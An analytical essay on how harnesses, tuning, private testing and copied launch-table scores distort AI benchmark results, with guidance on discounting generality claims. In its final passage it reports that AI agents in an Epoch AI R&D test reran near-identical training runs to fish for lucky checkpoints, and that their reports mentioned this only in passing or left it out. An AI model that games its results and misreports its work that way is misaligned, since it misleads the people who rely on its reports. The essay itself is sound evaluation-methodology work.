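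| How much reasoning to request | Several levels, each with its own score | Only the highest level |
| When to stop | After five times the human number of actions on a level | At the game's own limit |
| How many attempts to count | One | The average of several |
| Which action to carry out | The last one in the reply | One in a required format |
| How to score | Efficiency compared with people, squared | Share of levels completed |

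With two options in each row, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible experiments on the same model and games.

Some of these choices, such as stopping a model once it has taken five times as many actions as a person needs, barely affect the score. If a person needs 10 actions for a level and the model needs 100, the model scores (10/100)² = 1% for that level. Even a model that finishes at five times the person's count gets only 4%, so stopping it there barely lowers its score. The memory rule had a very large effect, though it looks just as minor.

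Michelle Vaccaro, in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists 31 such choices in seven groups: the model, its tools and surroundings, the prompt, the design of the experiment, the handling of responses, the analysis and the reporting. The list is for studies of how models behave, and Vaccaro illustrates it with anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull someone's estimate towards it. The experiment crossed nine models, three system prompts, three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers:

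9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430

Some of the 2,430 versions showed anchoring stronger than is typical in people, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. Part of that spread probably reflects real differences between models and questions. But selective reporting could make a result look more general than it is. There are 84 ways to choose three models out of nine, so a researcher could choose three that agree and report "consistent evidence across three models".

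Vaccaro considers ordinary benchmarks less open to this kind of search because their questions and metrics are fixed. Agent benchmarks fix the tasks but often not the harness. Cost limits the search to some extent, since one run of a leading model on ARC-AGI-3 can cost tens of thousands of dollars. That expense is a serious obstacle for a university group, but much less so for the company that built the model.

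### The same models in different harnesses

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks, in 21,730 attempts. On two of the benchmarks, they compared a harness written for that benchmark with a generalist harness that used the same prompts and tools on every benchmark. The specialized harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where the agent has to reproduce the results of published research from its code, and in 11 of 12 on a short version of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark.

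If the two harnesses were equally good, a given one would win at least 9 of 12 comparisons about 7% of the time, and at least 11 of 12 about 0.3% of the time. The 12 comparisons aren't fully independent, because they include some models twice, at different levels of reasoning effort. The result for programming is therefore much firmer than the one for reproducing research. The generalist harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons, but Kapoor and colleagues describe its loss of accuracy as substantial.

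This loss resembles the drop in score when a system is tuned across environments instead of separately for each one. Someone with a new kind of task has only a generalist harness until they write a better one, so the generalist score is the more useful guide to the performance they will get at first.

The choice of harness can also determine which company's models look better. On Online Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on live websites, Claude models did better with a harness called BrowserUse, and OpenAI's models did better with one called SeeAct. A study that used the same one for every model would still have unintentionally favored one company. Even comparisons in a common harness were rare before this work, and only two of the nine benchmarks had them for four or more of the models.

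Kapoor and colleagues also used a language model to search the agents' logs for problems, and found faults that lowered scores. On three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. Not every obstacle caused the failure, so the 40% figure doesn't measure how many tasks the agents would otherwise have solved. On AssistantBench, which tests web research, the instructions told agents not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but declined to answer because it wasn't sure the information was enough.

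### How two settings hid most of a model's ability

ARC Prize's official ARC-AGI-3 tests used a minimal harness, because some program had to decide what the model would see on each turn. ARC Prize originally described the tests as using no harness.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports early scores of only 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces to learn how the models had approached the games. In July, OpenAI examined the runs of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the model's confusion to the harness, the software around the model. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of moves and some brief notes. Once the record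 passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and using compaction, which summarizes a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, neither of which is designed for puzzle games.

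A company has an obvious interest in finding that a test underrated its model. But ARC Prize then ran a similar comparison itself on its semi-private games, which the public can't see. ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reports scores for OpenAI's next major model in two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves its reasoning and uses compaction:

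| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The weights and the games are the same in all twelve results, which range from 17.5% to 99.9%. Reasoning effort barely mattered with the Provider Adapter harness, but a reader who saw only the Standard column would conclude that it matters a great deal on these games. ARC Prize doesn't average over several runs, so the small differences in the Provider Adapter column may be due to chance. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper at every level of effort.

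The 62.7% score measures how well a model performs when its only memory is its own notes, which is reasonable to test. ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness provides everything needed to solve a game, and that a future general intelligence should manage with it. But the score is a poor estimate of what the model can do in the products people use.

The harness doesn't explain all of the progress on this test either. With ARC Prize's minimal interface, the best semi-private score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-July to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in early September. That rise came mostly from better models. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed scores between 97% and 100% for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra needed the provider adapter to reach 100%.

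When two harnesses are in use, it is easy to compare the wrong scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the two scores can't show which model was better because they come from different games and setups. OpenAI's score comes from the public games and its own settings, while the Opus 5 score is a verified one, which ARC Prize produces with its semi-private games and its own software. ARC Prize called the public games easier in its launch paper but calls them harder in its current testing policy.

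François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, said different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue" but are acceptable if the settings and costs are clear. ARC Prize now labels each result with its harness and disables extra tools unless it states otherwise.

### When the harness does the work

ARC Prize had good reasons for starting with so little, because a harness can contain the solution. To prove this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' actions, so its score is not evidence of any model's ability. ARC Prize calls this task-specific overfitting, which happens when someone who knows the games trains a model on them or writes software around them. It also warns of domain-specific overfitting, where a system suits ARC-AGI-3 games in general but nothing else.

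Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers hadn't seen. One of these harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

Neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games the researchers built the harness for, so this example shows that a harness can carry over almost perfectly to one new game and not at all to another. *ARC-AGI-3* instead presents it as evidence that success on seen games doesn't carry over to unseen ones. The two scores average about 49%, which is far from the score on either game.

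Zeng, Wang and colleagues later reported much higher public scores in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness, Schema, was designed for the benchmark and makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema. On the same games, it had scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with two general settings changed.

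The last figure also depends on a retry rule. Schema's developers reran every game that scored below 80, using more reasoning effort, and kept the higher score. A model that scores 90 on a game half the time and 10 the other half would average 50 with one attempt. Under the retry rule, its expected score would rise to 70, because it would keep every 90 and replace each 10 with a second attempt that averages 50.

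This can't account for most of Schema's result. If each game were simply won or lost, and the second try were no better than the first, a final score of 95% would require an average success rate of at least 78% on the first try. Zeng and colleagues also disclose the rule. But the rule uses the official score to decide when to try again, and a user in a new domain may not have one.

Results on hidden games are better evidence that a purpose-built system has learned more than the public examples. The evidence from ARC Prize's contest, which uses a fully private set of games, is mixed. One entry won an interim prize with a run that switched off all of its extra components, and its author found that checks on the public games didn't reliably predict the leaderboard. But according to Faisal, the eventual winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, so purpose-built systems can evidently handle new ARC-AGI-3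 games quite well. The contest doesn't test whether they are useful outside ARC-AGI-3.

Ordinary harnesses can inflate scores by accident. Kapoor and colleagues found that a harness in the official code for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, included real test examples in its prompt. They noticed only after paying for the runs, and then discarded the results. Tools can also leak answers. In eight cases on AssistantBench, an agent with web access found the benchmark's answers online.

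Long video games raise the same problem, because the software around the model can give it a map, coordinates or advice about where to go next. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat *Pokémon FireRed* with a vision-only harness. Without that detail, readers couldn't tell how much of the navigation the model had done itself.

### Testing 27 versions and publishing one

A developer can also keep the test conditions fixed and choose among models. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rate each model, much as chess players are rated from their wins and losses.

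In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues audited two million of these contests and found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, Google had 10 private versions on the main leaderboard and Meta, shortly before releasing Llama 4, had 27. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. There was also no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

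Two identical copies of a small model, submitted to see how much scores could vary by chance, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different candidate versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Each identical copy had an error margin of about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 points if the margin is a 95% interval. By the formula for the best of several tries, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about two standard deviations, or a little over 20 points, above their true score through luck alone.

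Singh and colleagues report larger gains in simulations where the versions differed in quality, but their figures don't agree. They give about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another, so only the direction of the effect is certain.

Rating the model only on votes cast after its release would remove the part of its score that came from luck. Any real advantage with Arena voters would remain, and a version can please these voters without being better at anything else.

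One of the paper's experiments shows how this could happen. The researchers kept the amount of training data fixed and raised the share from the Arena from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the Arena data had limited benefit on other tasks. Companies with many models on the site receive far more of this data. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with openly available weights together received less than 30%.

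Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained about its treatment there. They disclose this, and the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's motives. They also accept that private testing has legitimate uses, since every developer has to choose among several candidates. They mainly propose that the site publish the score of every version it tests, including those a company decides not to release.

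### What the launch tables of late 2026 disclose

Four companies released major models in the first week of September 2026, and each published a table comparing its model with rivals. Marie (2026) traced where the numbers came from in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*. On DeepSWE, a benchmark for programming agents, the launch scores were 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3.

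The scores in the companies' comparison tables come from separate tests, although they look like the results of one experiment, and the companies only partly disclosed the test conditions. Google and Meta said on methodology pages that many of the scores for rival models came from public leaderboards or from the rivals themselves. OpenAI's table contains whole sequences of numbers that also appear in Anthropic's, which Marie takes as strong evidence of copying.

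A company can give its own model the newest harness and the most reasoning effort, then compare the result with an older published score that a rival got with less. Copying a published score isn't wrong, and it may be fairer than running the rival's model badly. The highest and lowest DeepSWE scores differ by 8 points. For comparison, Marie notes that SWE-agent, an early programming harness, raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 points without changing the model's weights.

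Where two companies published different scores for the same model, the differences were sometimes far larger:

| Model and benchmark | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Meta's table has the higher scores on AutomationBench and the lower one on OSWorld, so neither company was consistently harsher on other companies' models. Marie suggests that the benchmark versions, harnesses, budgets or scoring differed. Opus 5 scores higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in both tables, so their order is more believable than either pair of scores. Someone estimating the share of such tasks that an AI agent could automate would get about a quarter from one table and about half from the other.

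Even full disclosure of the set-up would not establish what a benchmark measures. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measures the ability it is supposed to measure (construct validity), and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Almost half of the papers that defined the ability used a definition that experts dispute.

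When two reviewers judged the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The figure for statistics is low enough that this uncertainty hardly matters.

Many of the reasoning results that shrank when other researchers re-ran the tests came from AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. Bean and colleagues note that its problems therefore use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can do similar problems with awkward numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks also required answers in a particular format. A model may fail such a test because of the format, or improve on it by learning only the format, as Lyu found with boxed answers.

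### When a claim should name the harness

Many developers think it makes little sense to separate a model from its harness, since nobody uses a bare model. Companies train their models to work with particular kinds of memory and tools, and customers get them all together. Useful techniques also move from the harness into the model. ARC Prize gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting models and later became part of their training. On this view, 99.9% is the natural score to quote for GPT-6 Astra, because nobody sells the version that scored 62.7%.

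This is persuasive for the settings OpenAI changed, because the same memory features are useful for conversation, programming and puzzle games. It is much less persuasive for a harness that people wrote for one benchmark, because part of that system's success comes from their knowledge of the task, and someone would have to supply equivalent knowledge for a new domain.

The useful test of a generality claim is whether anyone has to rewrite the harness for the next domain. If one model handles fifty domains with one harness, the result is a single-model claim in the full sense. If people write a new harness for each domain, the claim about the whole system is closer to a reconfigured-algorithm claim, even though the weights stay the same. Such a result shows that a competent team can get the model to work in each domain, and the time the team needed is part of the result.

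Models have begun to write their own tools, which makes this distinction less clear. ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it run code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, added one for combat and another to predict patrols, and checked its predictions against what it saw. People supplied the environment for running code, but not the maze solver. The ability to build the tools it needs in an unfamiliar domain counts towards a model's own generality, and a test that banned tools would not measure that ability.

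Anyone making a claim about an agent test should name both the model and the harness, and say whether the harness was built for that test. Leaving out the harness is more defensible when a model has done about equally well in several harnesses that nobody designed for the task. Negative claims need this detail at least as much as positive ones. In spring 2026, language models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 with software that deleted their reasoning after every move. Summarizing this as "language models can't learn unfamiliar games" would have seemed fair, but it would have left out the detail that suggested trying software that kept the reasoning.

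## How a forecaster should discount a generality claim

People who agree on every reported score can still disagree about how well a method will work in other domains. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, and Robin Hanson, an economist, disagreed in this way about AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself. They had been debating since 2008 whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind, which they called "foom". AlphaGo Zero was not such a system, but both thought it mattered how much people could infer from its success about AI in general.

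### Two readings of AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took the program's simplicity as evidence that powerful AI may need few specialized parts. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. AlphaGo Zero used no human games and no handcrafted features, and it had one neural network where its predecessor had two.
2. After three days of self-play it was superhuman, and it became the strongest AlphaGo yet. Centuries of human Go knowledge had turned out to be unnecessary.
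3. On Hanson's view, accumulated knowledge and specialized components from many companies should limit what any one AI project can do.
4. Yet one laboratory went from programs that had never come close to beating a professional to programs far above any human in about two years, mostly by improving and simplifying the design.
5. The result therefore counts against Hanson's view, even though AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI".

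Hanson replied with a different account of what the debate was about:

1. The question is whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the whole economy.
2. Computer science has produced simple, general tools for decades. Sorting algorithms and linear regression are superhuman at many specific jobs.
3. These tools have not come close to producing human-level AI. People solve most problems with complicated combinations of them, and managing the complexity is the hard part.
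4. AlphaGo Zero is one more tool of this kind.
5. Finding one more tool says little about how many a general intelligence would need.

Yudkowsky's argument depends heavily on what Hanson's view predicted about Go. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on the debate, Hanson answered that his view had always allowed narrow tools to make quick progress without human knowledge. If so, both men should have found AlphaGo Zero about equally unsurprising, and it should hardly have changed either man's view.

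Hanson's reply has a weakness too. AlphaGo Zero replaced a more complicated program and played better, which is some evidence that a good tool can remove complexity as well as add to the toolbox. Someone who calls every success "one more tool" needs to say in advance how broad a tool would have to be to count as more than that. Hanson did say to look at the complexity of the strongest broad systems once they existed.

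### What language models did to both arguments

Large language models are the closest thing so far to the broad systems Hanson had in mind, and they gave each side evidence for a different premise.

Yudkowsky's premise about simple design held up well. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was mostly one very large network of a standard type, and it could attempt many tasks that had previously needed separate programs. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, pointed out in a comment under Yudkowsky's post that an off-the-shelf design with a lot of computing power had beaten many specialized algorithms without extra training for their tasks.

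The premise that AI can discard human knowledge held up much worse. Developers train language models on a large share of everything people have written, and they work hard to choose the mixture. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that Google's PaLM 2 paper credited more people for the data than for the architecture. DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II also needed human games to get started. AlphaGo Zero could do without human data because the rules of Go, supplied as a perfect simulator, contain everything a player needs to know, which is true of few other subjects.

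The idea that one laboratory might pull far ahead has mostly favoured Hanson so far. Kokotajlo thought GPT-3 was a year or two ahead of its rivals before they caught up. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's capability index, and that Google's best model was close behind. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress.)

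The retrospective, written when GPT-4 was new, gives Hanson a slightly better record overall, though it finds some of the most interesting questions almost impossible to score. Yudkowsky later recalled arguing in the debate that general-purpose designs would work across domains, using the example that humans have no part of the brain for designing cars. The retrospective found no such claim in the text of the debate. Yudkowsky did say similar things there, but they were about how broad a human-level AI would be, not how simple it would be.

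### The odds calculation

Bayes' rule shows where the two men disagreed, and it works for any generality claim:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(report if the method is general) / P(report if it is not)

The prior odds are what the forecaster believed before seeing the report. The last probability is the false-report rate. It includes fraud and error, but mostly reflects accurate reports of methods that would fail elsewhere and succeeded because the researchers happened to choose settings and environments that suited the methods.

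Suppose a forecaster gives a method a 20% chance of being general, which is odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A general method would produce an impressive report 90% of the time. With a false-report rate of 30%, the posterior odds are 0.25 × 0.9/0.3 = 0.75, and the probability is 0.75/1.75, or 43%. Other rates give very different answers:

| False-report rate | How much the report multiplies the odds | Probability that the method is general |
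|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 30% | 3 | 43% |
| 10% | 9 | 69% |
| 3% | 30 | 88% |

These numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured the rates. Raising the 90% to 100% in the 30% row only changes the answer from 43% to 45%, so the rate at which good methods produce good reports hardly matters. A forecaster should therefore spend nearly all the available time estimating the false-report rate.

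Unreported attempts quickly raise the rate of false reports. If a method with no generality passes a test 3% of the time, a team that tries 12 unrelated versions of such a method and publishes whichever one passes has a 31% chance of making a false report (1 − 0.97¹²). A reader who knew only about the final version would be 88% confident that the method is general, when the right figure is about 45%.

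The same calculation describes the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky over AlphaGo Zero, whose results both accepted. The hypothesis was that powerful AI needs few specialized parts. Hanson thought such a program was nearly as likely if the hypothesis was false, say 80% compared with 90% if it was true, which would raise a 20% prior only to 22%. If Yudkowsky thought the program was much less likely if the hypothesis was false, say 30%, the same prior would rise to 43%. AlphaGo Zero was much stronger evidence for the narrower hypothesis that its method could learn other board games, which AlphaZero soon confirmed, though with the rules and tree search still built in.

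### Facts that change the false-report rate

A reader usually can't see how many versions a team tried, but some visible features of a study make a misleading report less likely.

The most valuable detail a paper can report is probably that the team froze its settings before testing, although the team could still have left out a domain where the method failed.

That problem is smaller when outsiders choose the domains, particularly if they choose after the method is public. A standard benchmark suite helps less than it seems to, because researchers have usually seen how earlier methods performed on it.

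When a paper reports its tuning budget, readers can estimate how much tuning inflated the generality claim instead of guessing. Most papers don't report it, so leaving it out is weak evidence that the budget was large.

Independent re-runs deal with lucky seeds, faulty code and unfair baselines, but they do little about the choice of environments if the second team uses the same ones. Two independent reports, each with a false-report rate of 30%, would raise a 20% prior to 69%. Two studies on the same 26 Atari games are not fully independent, because a favorable choice of games would help both. A forecaster who multiplies the odds by the full amount for each study will be overconfident.

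Often the facts are missing. In the same October newsletter, Mantell and Stewart summarized Epoch AI's latest reviews of AI benchmarks. The reviewers graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and couldn't find enough information to reach a verdict on another four.

### Levels and trends

Many forecasts depend on how fast scores are rising, and inflated scores don't necessarily mean an inflated trend. Suppose three successive models report 50, 60 and 70:

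| | First model | Second | Third | Gain per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 50 | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| True score if inflation is always 10 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| True score if inflation is 5, then 10, then 15 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 5 |

If scores are inflated by a constant amount, a forecaster who ignores the inflation will overestimate ability but still get the rate of progress right. If inflation grows over time, true progress is slower than reported, for example half as fast. Inflation could well grow as a benchmark ages and its questions spread through training data. Weak test software can also exaggerate progress, even when it makes every score too low. If early tests understate ability by 20 points and later ones by 5, reported progress is 15 points too large.

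METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, measured both kinds of error in one study of programming. METR (2026) asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 code changes that AI had written to solve problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, without telling them who or what wrote each one. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's automated tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they reject good human work. On average, the share they accepted was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

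The acceptance rate also rose more slowly than the benchmark score, by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is not evidence of a difference. So this study supports a large discount on the level of the benchmark score but doesn't settle whether to discount its trend. This is probably common, because estimating a change in score inflation takes far more data than showing that some inflation exists.

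### How METR's time horizons depend on tasks and harness

METR is better known for its time horizons, which many forecasters extrapolate. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it should complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. To estimate it, METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, then fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to how long people took.

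METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes one of the best safeguards against tailoring a harness, the software around a model, to the test tasks. Staff choose each model's harness and fix spurious failures using only a small development set of tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set and check suspicious successes for cheating.

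METR's time-horizon tasks mostly cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each needs a clear answer that can be checked automatically. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a two-hour horizon describes performance on a certain kind of two-hour task. METR also warned in 2026 that the task suite it was then using couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

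A January 2026 revision of the suite showed how much these choices matter. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15, changed 53 others and moved to a different software framework. The estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The estimate since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models.

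To isolate the effect of the new framework, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both the old and new frameworks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 122 minutes to 164, and GPT-4o from 9.2 to 6.0. Both changes are well within the error margins, and METR attributes only a small share of the overall revision to the framework. Both of METR's frameworks were probably adequate, unlike the original ARC-AGI-3 software.

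The change in doubling time from 165 to 131 days matters more to a forecaster than it looks, because it raises the growth in horizons from about 4.6-fold to about 6.9-fold a year. Over two years, the growth rises from 21-fold to 48-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably follow a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so a slightly different trend. *METR Time Horizons* treats the faster estimate as the main news of the update. It puts recent progress at about tenfold a year and takes this as a sign of short timelines to human-level AI, with a median of three years.

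*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including tasks that some people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 131 days, that is about 1.2 doublings, which would shift the date of any milestone by roughly five months. An error of that size is tolerable for most purposes. Whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people remains untested, and if it did, the doubling time could change too.

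AI time horizons may grow steadily in minutes even when the difficulty of the tasks AI can complete grows unevenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This may explain part of the rapid early growth in horizons.

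The discount should also depend on which skills each company trains for. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for leading models at the time, mostly cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning jobs. One or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's time horizon, and developers were already training for these skills. This training has the same effect on METR's chart whatever the motive, though developers have commercial reasons for it and the post doesn't accuse them of trying to look good on the chart.

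METR has responded by widening the suite in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgment. On one of the judgment tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Performance on checkable tasks continued to improve exponentially. A forecaster extrapolating the main trend to research as a whole would want to know how quickly performance on the judgment tasks is improving, which a single round of results can't show.

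### What Epoch's index averages over

Epoch AI's capability index combines many benchmarks that other people chose, so no single benchmark can decide the result. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A developer who wanted to inflate the index would have to inflate scores on many benchmarks at once. Ho and colleagues checked for this and found no significant sign of it.

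Combining benchmarks into one index still involves choices. Ho and colleagues say the benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the weight without changing the questions. Epoch runs some of the tests itself with a consistent setup, but outside scores generally come from different harnesses for different models. The index can't separate a better model from better software around it. A single number can also hide specialization. For example, Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images.

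Ho and colleagues measured how often their method gives a false positive, which is rarely done. To test whether it could detect a sudden doubling in the speed of AI progress, they ran it on simulated data with no acceleration. It reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the conditions. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a positive result could multiply the odds by no more than 1/0.38 = 2.6, so a forecaster with a 20% prior should end up at most at about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend the method as an alarm that calls for a closer look.

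In November 2026, METR published a closer look at one company, Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. The 38% rate doesn't apply directly, because METR had extensive inside access and didn't depend on the index alone. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so readers have to decide how far to trust METR's judgment without being able to check most of the evidence behind it.

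A high rank on the index also doesn't imply competence at a particular job. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch staff gave six models tasks from their own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two earned 65% of the available marks. Hong repeated the test with newer models, including the two at the top of the index, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

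### Reasons to discount less

A forecaster who has read this much about inflated generality claims may discount them too heavily. At least four reasons favor a smaller discount, though some are stronger than others.

People who deploy a method will tune it too. If a company can do 50 trial runs in a realistic simulator, the score with tuning for each environment is close to what it will get, and subtracting the benefit of tuning would be a mistake. The discount should be large only for users who have few chances to experiment, such as the operator of a live cooling system. Even they can start from settings that worked well in other environments.

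Weak test setups understate ability, sometimes by more than tuning overstates it. In METR's study with the maintainers, a mild example, the AI systems had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise the code after a review. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the rejected changes, so part of the 24-point gap comes from how people used the models.

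People often cite the record of past sceptics as a third reason. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that AlphaGo's approach would suit chess badly because chess rewards fast calculation more than subtle judgment. The commenter expected it to lose to Stockfish, the leading chess program, on equal hardware. In December 2017, DeepMind announced that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish. More recently, anyone who took the first ARC-AGI-3 scores as a lasting limit on language models was wrong within months.

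This warning is fair, but people easily remember the sceptics who were wrong and forget the generality claims that failed. The same commenter calculated that AlphaZero had perhaps 5,000 times as much processing power as Stockfish, enough to explain its whole lead, so the prediction about equal hardware may have been right. Hanson, the more sceptical party in the foom debate, also came out slightly ahead in the retrospective. A poor record among sceptics is a reason to start from a higher prior, but it doesn't make any particular report more reliable.

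### Can AI do the tuning?

The fourth reason is that software can do the tuning. If an AI agent can adapt a method to any new domain with little effort, then a claim that the method works when reconfigured for each domain is nearly as useful as a claim that it works with one fixed configuration, and hyperparameter sensitivity no longer matters much. Eimer and colleagues found that automatic search already works for ordinary settings.

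*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of a much more ambitious version of this idea. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a way of training language models that beat a strong existing one. Each got 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access. Epoch AI used a method from a recent paper as the standard for comparison, published too late for either model to have seen it.

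Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it slowed training, and part of its gain came from re-running the same thing until the score went up. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye credit it with 15%.

The repeated training runs matter more here than the 15%. When the models got stuck, they repeated nearly identical runs so that chance would make a useless method look better. An agent can do ten such runs overnight, without the boredom or embarrassment that might stop a person. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the runs were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report left them out.

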